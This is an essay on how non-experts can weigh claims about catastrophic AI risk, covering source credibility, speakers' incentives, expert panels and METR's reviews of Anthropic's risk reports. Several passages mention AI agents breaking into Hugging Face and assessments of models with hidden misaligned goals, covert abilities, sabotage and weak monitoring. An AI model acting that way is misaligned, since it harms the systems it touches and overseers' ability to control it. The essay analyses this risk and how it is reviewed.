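The experiment shows that a scientist's name adds little to a message full of figures about electricity, but it is much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI takeover the way they can measure electricity, so a listener has more reason to care who is estimating it. Neither source in the experiment had an obvious interest in the answer, and a chief executive and a campaigner might have produced very different results.

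People who read the bad news about electricity also became gloomier about AI's effect on humanity, by 10.5 points. Opinions on that question are probably not very firm if a message about power stations can shift them.

An experiment in China compared more sources. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes how 635 adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock social media post about an AI risk. The post came from scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science influencer or an AI, and the risk was either visible or invisible. Participants rated how credible the post was, how much they feared AI, and how much they trusted AI and science before and after reading.

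Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, analysed American news coverage of AI and prominent people's public statements about it. They also ran a survey experiment that varied a message's content and source, then measured support for regulation.

Zhang's description of the data and Mitts and Raviv's summary give the studies' designs but not their results. Zhang's study is the better test of whether people discount speakers with a stake in the issue, because its sources include AI companies. But it has only about 106 people per source, so it can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Chinese readers may also view government and media very differently than Americans do. Mitts and Raviv's messages were about racial bias, jobs and the social effects of chatbots. Someone might trust a newspaper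 on job losses, which its reporters can investigate directly, but not on extinction.

The closest evidence on catastrophic risk comes from focus groups, which are much weaker than experiments. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions to a script as they heard it. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

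For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and the risk no longer seemed far-fetched to them. A real event apparently persuaded people better than famous names did. But Engagious also changed the script in other ways, such as by admitting that the subject sounded like science fiction. The new script gave only the worrying account of the break-in and left out Yann LeCun's view that the agents had simply done what people asked.

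### What each speaker stands to gain

People can mislead listeners about AI without wanting a catastrophe. They may slant what they say to make money, get attention or avoid trouble.

| Speaker | Possible gains from alarm | Possible gains from reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | A product that sounds powerful, a name for honesty, rules that suit the company | Customers, fewer restrictions, fewer lawsuits |
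| Independent academics | Press attention, grants for safety research | Industry grants and consultancy, freedom to continue their own work |
| Former employees | A public following, a job in the safety movement | A higher price for any shares they kept, good relations with future employers |
| Campaign groups | Donations and members | Industry support, for groups that want faster development |
| Investors | More demand for safety products they have invested in | A higher share price |

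Every row has an entry in both columns, so a speaker's occupation alone doesn't show which way to correct for bias. The categories also overlap. Yoshua Bengio, for example, is a professor who also founded a non-profit that needs funding.

Former employees are often the most interesting of these speakers because they have worked inside a company and no longer depend on its salary. On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. According to Fortune, he wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes a surge of public attention in the days after his announcement, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

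Someone who resigns usually gives something up, so a resignation is a more credible signal than a post from someone with nothing to lose. But a listener would need to know how much Coxon gave up, including whether he kept any shares. She also hears from only some of the people who leave, because those who leave a well-run company for ordinary reasons, such as a shorter commute, get little public attention.

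Silence is hard to interpret too, because former staff who don't complain may be satisfied or may be bound by an agreement that forbids it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary of a critic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the allegation that Anthropic's severance agreements once contained concealed clauses against criticising the company.

Evan Hubinger, a current alignment research lead at Anthropic, partly backed Coxon. He said the company was trying its best but wasn't clearly on track to make AI behave as intended, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. This criticism could embarrass his employer just before it sold shares to the public, so it deserves more weight than praise from him would. But quoting only the criticism would misrepresent him, because he also considered today's models low risk and was worried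 about future systems that could repeatedly improve themselves.

Investors' interests seem simpler, but some of Anthropic's early backers also paid for safety work. In the LessWrong forum discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, one participant asks whether that work made up for the AI development that the same people funded. The person replying accepts that it isn't even certain whether the overall effect was good or bad.

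A company's share price is a poor cue to catastrophic risk. Investors can make money by betting against a company if they expect its chatbot to lose customers, but not if they expect it to kill everyone, because nobody would be alive to pay them. A high price therefore shows that investors expect profits if things go well, but it shows very little about how likely that outcome is.

### Two readings of a company's warning

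Company leaders who warn about their own products are the hardest speakers to interpret. On one reading, the warning is credible because it is bad for business. People would believe a car maker that called its brakes unreliable, because saying so would lose it customers. The State of AI, an industry website, argues that if Anthropic described the danger to investors in the words its own staff use, lawyers, hostile senators and people betting against its shares could use those words against it.

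But risk warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of candour, because companies include them partly to protect themselves. Investors who lose money can sue over a danger the company knew about and left out, so omitting a warning may cost the company even more than including it.

On the other reading, the warning is promotion. Unlike a warning about faulty brakes, a warning that an AI could take over the world implies that the product is very capable. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says that Anthropic has used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She also thinks it has focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on the harm that current AI can do.

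A company's warnings can also help it get rules it likes. In October 2026, a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked to the press. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft put ideas it had promoted for months into legal language for a few congressional offices, and didn't include everything the company wanted. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and is unpersuaded. In a later post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he calls the draft stronger than an existing bill, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts it would have been better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

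This doesn't settle what Anthropic wanted. A company that sincerely feared AI might prefer one national law to fifty different ones, and so might a company that only wanted less paperwork. Asking for regulation isn't in itself a sacrifice, so it is better evidence of sincerity when the rule would cost the company more than it would cost its rivals.

A listener doesn't have to choose between the readings before learning from a warning. Suppose she puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent and thinks a company's leader would give a warning 60 per cent of the time if AI were dangerous. How often he would warn if AI were safe depends on his motives:

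- If warnings only hurt the company, he might give one 10 per cent of the time. The warning is then six times as probable if AI is dangerous, and her estimate rises to 40 per cent.
- If warnings are good publicity, he might give one 50 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, and her estimate rises to 12 per cent.
- If she thinks the two motives equally likely, he would warn 30 per cent of the time on average. The ratio is 2, and her estimate rises to 18 per cent.

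Even a fairly cynical listener should give the warning some weight, because a leader who gains from warning might also believe what he says. But the last result is much closer to 12 per cent than to 40, so a listener who seriously suspects marketing should discount most of the warning. The conservatives in the focus groups may have reacted to Musk, Altman and Amodei in roughly this way.

### A statement signed by opponents

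On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its central claim is that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its safety reputation to win over investors, employees and the public. It also accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

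The timing was deliberate, since Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

The signers have very different views of AI. They include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99 per cent; and Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) identifies Verdon as the founder of e/acc, a movement whose supporters want AI built as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, said the signers "disagree on almost everything".

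The statement does not show that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. If both people who expect disaster and people who dismiss it sign, then signatures are about equally likely whether or not the danger is real. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and a reader who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent before seeing the statement should keep that estimate.

The signatures are better evidence about Anthropic's conduct. Soares and Verdon come from different schools of thought, so they are less likely to be repeating each other than two people from the same school would be. Suppose a reader is undecided about whether Anthropic has broken its promises, and thinks each camp would sign 60 per cent of the time if it had and 20 per cent if it hadn't. If the camps decide independently and both sign, her odds that it has are multiplied by nine, which takes her from 50 to 90 per cent.

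That result depends on the 20 per cent figure. People with different theories about AI can dislike the same company, and some signers have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded its rival xAI and now runs another AI company. If each camp would sign half the time even if the charge were false, the reader should be only 59 per cent confident that the charge is true.

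Safety researchers' criticism of Anthropic would normally be the more telling, since the company has long presented itself as their ally. But *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it, so by November some of these researchers were not reluctant to criticize Anthropic.

The signers may not mean the same thing. By "not a safe AI company," Soares presumably means that Anthropic could lose control of what it builds. An accelerationist is more likely to fear that one company will have too much power. People could also sign the phrase about self-serving regulation for opposite reasons. Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, while someone who dislikes AI regulation could object that the company asks for any. A reader who learns that both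 camps oppose Anthropic's lobbying still doesn't know whether they want stricter or looser laws.

The statement also does not rank Anthropic below its competitors. Its introduction describes all the companies as racing towards superintelligence and singles out Anthropic for claiming to be different. Someone could sign it and still think Anthropic is the safest of the large AI companies. Mowshowitz similarly writes that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

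The number of signatures adds little information, because anyone can sign through a form on the website and nobody knows how many people saw the statement and declined. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November, and there were more than 1,000 five days later. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are not among the 92 signers the website names. They may have disagreed with the statement, disliked its wording or never received an invitation.

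Many of the 92 are eminent in other fields, including mathematics, moral philosophy and fiction. A Fields Medal doesn't qualify anyone to estimate the chance that an AI escapes control. But judging whether a company has kept a promise takes no technical training, so the novelists can assess that charge as well as the computer scientists can.

Anthropic answered a similar accusation in September, after Coxon resigned. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson who said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. When the shares began trading, Amodei told the audience that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

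Neither remark addresses the Center for AI Safety's charge that Anthropic weakened its responsible scaling policy in February by dropping its commitments to pause even if its rivals carried on. The policy, which the company pointed to in September, sets out when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards. This charge is the easiest to check because readers can compare the old and new versions of the policy without trusting either side, though they would still have to judge whether a pause by one company would have made anyone safer.

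## Panels and reports that summarise the disagreement

A reader would need an evening to compare the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy, but an institution could do it once for everybody. It could also summarise the wider dispute, giving people who can't choose between Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun one cue that takes account of both views. Governments have tried this with a joint report by experts, and forecasters have tried it by having opponents work together. Anthropic has let outsiders review its claims, and Oregon has asked randomly chosen voters to study ballot measures on behalf of other voters.

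### A report with a hundred contributors

The governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February.

Yoshua Bengio chairs the project and is ultimately responsible for the text. More than thirty people wrote it, and over a hundred experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated someone to an advisory panel. China nominated a member, but the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, did not. The panel gave only technical feedback, so governments could choose some of the people who commented on drafts but could not dictate the result. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also sent comments.

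The report's contributors were more varied than someone who knows Bengio's opinions might expect. Hinton was a senior adviser, and LeCun was neither a writer nor a senior adviser. But Arvind Narayanan also advised and Sayash Kapoor helped write the report, and both are well-known critics of the idea that AI will soon become superintelligent. The report doesn't necessarily represent any one contributor's views, so readers can't assume that Hinton or Narayanan endorses all of it.

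The writers handle some disputes well. On jobs, they explain that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect much lower wages and employment. They trace part of this disagreement to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly every task more cheaply than people. A reader with a view on that question can tell which economists' conclusions fit it.

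Bengio and colleagues are less helpful on loss of control, which they define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In the executive summary, they write that current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant areas. Later they write that the risk's "likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". An expert who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent and one who puts it at 20 per cent could both accept all of this. Such wording lets a hundred people work on the same document, but it gives a reader who began at 10 per cent little reason to change that estimate.

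The writers also think AI progress could plausibly plateau before 2030, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. This fairly describes the range of opinion, but experts' estimates of the risk depend heavily on which of these they expect.

Another weakness is that the report covers only evidence published before December 2025, so a voter who read it in October 2026 would have found nothing about the July break-in at Hugging Face.

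The choice of subject can also mislead. This edition concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. Even if every sentence is fair, a reader could conclude that experts worry mainly about weapons and AI escaping human control. The writers say that they have narrowed the scope. They make no specific policy recommendations, so a voter can learn from the report how well current safeguards work, but not whether to support a particular bill.

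### Opponents who look for the source of their disagreement

A joint report tends to settle on wording that everyone can accept, whereas in an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out exactly where their views differ.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in which specialists and generalist forecasters disagreed widely about the main threats to humanity. To find out why, it brought together 22 people from both backgrounds in April and May 2023, some concerned about AI and some sceptical. Neither side moved far towards the other. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, followed by a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

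This is only weak evidence that argument is useless. The institute chose just 22 people, and chose them because they disagreed. Experts with less settled opinions might have moved more. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners who start from the same prior can't knowingly go on disagreeing, even if they have seen different evidence. So if people knowingly go on disagreeing, either they started from different priors or at least one of them doubts the other's reasoning or is reasoning badly. More discussion won't necessarily change any of these.

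A layperson can still gain from such an exercise if it turns up a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change somebody's mind. Take a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a worried expert who puts it at 20. Both agree that it matters whether, by 2030, an AI can run a company for a year without human help. Their answers (the numbers are invented) might look like this:

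| | Chance that it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Risk if it doesn't | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 5% | 1.5% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Worried expert | 60% | 30% | 5% | 20% |

If the AI company appears, the gap between the two experts' estimates will shrink from a factor of 200 to a factor of 20, because the sceptic will have changed their estimate a lot. So a listener who can't tell today which expert is right still knows what news should change her mind, and she can check that news without understanding how the AI works.

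She also learns that the forecast about 2030 explains only part of the disagreement. The remaining factor of 20 concerns what happens afterwards, including whether people would keep control and how governments would respond to early accidents. She may know something about governments even if she knows nothing about neural networks. If the experts had differed mainly over how much delay is worth, she could have consulted her own values instead of trying to judge which experts were cleverer.

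"Experts still disagree after weeks of debate" fits into a headline much more easily than a table of conditional probabilities, but it could do harm. People who read only that the two camps can't agree may fall back on their own guesses, as Cameron's students did. A crux is also of little use to voters if it won't be resolved until after the vote.

### An outside reviewer

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, a 186-page assessment of the dangers of its own models. One chapter covers misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Anthropic bases its case on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that its safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if Anthropic has missed such misalignment.

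In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this case for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but did neither.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good aims. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version,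 they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

"METR agrees that the risk is low" is true, and it leaves out nearly everything a voter needs. To see why the reasons matter, treat a catastrophe as requiring three things: a model capable of causing one, a model with bad aims, and safeguards that fail. Here are two invented sets of estimates:

| | Capable enough | Bad aims | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk once a model is capable enough |
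|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who trusts the safeguards and training | 10% | 5% | 20% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Someone who relies on weak capabilities | 0.5% | 40% | 50% | 0.1% | 20% |

These two people agree completely about today's model. When a sufficiently capable model arrives, the first will put the risk at 1 per cent and the second at 20 per cent. A company that quoted the second person's verdict to support its safeguards would be reversing that verdict's meaning.

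Even a careful summary loses some of this. Mowshowitz headed a section of his October newsletter "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading includes the reservation about methods but omits the reason for the verdict, which readers need in order to judge how long the verdict will last.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the assessment, points out that the company had raised its own rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". A reader who learned only that the company and the reviewer agreed on "low" would probably feel reassured, without knowing that the rating had just got worse.

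METR has agreed with some of Anthropic's conclusions about risk, but with reservations. In March its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the danger of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. In May METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its argument that there was very little risk of its models automating research in a way that led to catastrophe. By November METR agreed that this risk had been low for the models of mid-July, but it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

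For the November work, METR saw far more of Anthropic's private information than Jurkovic and colleagues had in October, but its readers saw less of the important evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster, which may well be true. METR was free to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't check which one it chose.

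### Citizens who study on behalf of other voters

In 2010 Oregon began asking small groups of ordinary voters to examine ballot measures before an election. Each group, called a Citizens' Initiative Review, has 20 to 24 members, chosen at random but balanced to resemble the electorate. They study one measure for several days and write a statement of their findings, which the state prints in its voters' pamphlet.

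*Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* (Gastil, 2014) recommends such statements as a "deliberative cue". Voters who have no time to study an issue could at least follow people like themselves who have studied it. This is emulation again, but the sample is fairer than Bartels's, because a lottery picks both people who follow politics and people who ignore it, and the panel then informs them all.

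Other voters can learn more from the panel's vote when the margin is wide. If fully informed voters were evenly split, a random panel of 24 would divide 13 to 11 or more unevenly 84 per cent of the time, so a 13 to 11 vote is almost no evidence of which way informed voters lean. A split of 21 to 3 or wider would happen by chance in about one in 3,600 panels. Real panels give weaker evidence because the members talk to each other, and one persuasive person can move several votes.

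Voters can also use a statement for its facts and ignore the panel's opinion, and researchers have tested both uses. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (2018) reports that, in an online experiment, reading a 2010 statement changed Oregon voters' knowledge of the issue, how they weighed competing values and how they intended to vote. A telephone survey gave more mixed results.

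Most of the Oregon voters surveyed by telephone knew about the statements, and a large percentage had read them. These figures are probably too high. *The Citizens' Initiative Review*, a set of slides prepared for the state legislature, reports response rates of 9 per cent in 2010 and 4 per cent in 2012, and people who agree to a survey about ballot measures are more likely than most to read a voters' pamphlet.

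A larger test, *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023), confirmed that voters learned from the statements. It also found little directional motivated reasoning, the habit of accepting facts that suit one's side and resisting others. Some readers even seemed to become keener to get the facts right. This gives some hope that voters will accept a panel's facts whatever their party. It doesn't show that they will vote across party lines, since two people can learn the same facts about a prison measure and still disagree about whether to pass it.

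A panel on an AI bill could serve much the same purpose. In four days, 24 people could find out what the bill requires, who would pay and whether its supporters have described it honestly. They could also ask one witness to reply to the other's claim, which Boudreau's students could not do when they heard from two opposed experts.

The panellists would get stuck on the size of the catastrophic risk. After hearing Hinton and LeCun, they would face the same problem as any other layperson, and their four days would be much less time than participants had in the institute's exercise. The panel might split down the middle, which would give other voters no cue at all. A lopsided vote might be worse. If 20 of the 24 sided with the better speaker, the panel's statement would make the effect of one person's charm look like the considered judgement of the public.

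### Who checks the checkers

Somin's complaint about opinion leaders applies to all these bodies. Someone who can't judge the experts has to judge the panel that judges them, and it isn't obvious that she can do that any better.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. It takes no cash from the companies for its services but accepts valuable free use of their models. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges was responding to Dario Amodei's proposal that evaluators such as METR work inside AI companies, which Amodei compared to regulators placing supervisors in banks. Unlike a bank, which can't remove its supervisor, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

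That last point is the most serious, because a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. Some of the other points are weaker. For example, Gyges suspects that a grant reached METR indirectly from a funder backed by Anthropic investors, but admits to having no proof that anyone planned it. METR also said publicly in May that Anthropic's case was inadequate, and the company then gave it more access. Given the friendships, METR's criticisms deserve more weight than its agreement, but it plainly doesn't just approve whatever it receives.

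Oregon also provides some evidence for the objection. Gastil and colleagues found that people learned more from the statements if they already had more faith in deliberation, much as Levy would predict.

The reply is that most people know more about judging institutions than about judging AI risk. Anyone can ask who chose the members, whether opponents took part, who could block publication and whether the body has ever published something its hosts disliked. The answers are often public, as they are for METR and the International AI Safety Report. One critic can also check them on behalf of thousands of readers, which avoids the problem of rational ignorance. The critic may be biased too, but claims about who shares a building are much easier to settle than claims about superintelligence.

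This reply only partly works, because good design makes a panel more likely to be honest and on the listener's side but does little to help it know the answer. If the panel has only a one in five chance of knowing whether a treaty would prevent a catastrophe, then under the formula used for endorsers and parties, a listener who trusts it completely should move only from 50 to 60 per cent. If it has a 95 per cent chance of knowing what a bill requires, she should move to about 98 per cent.
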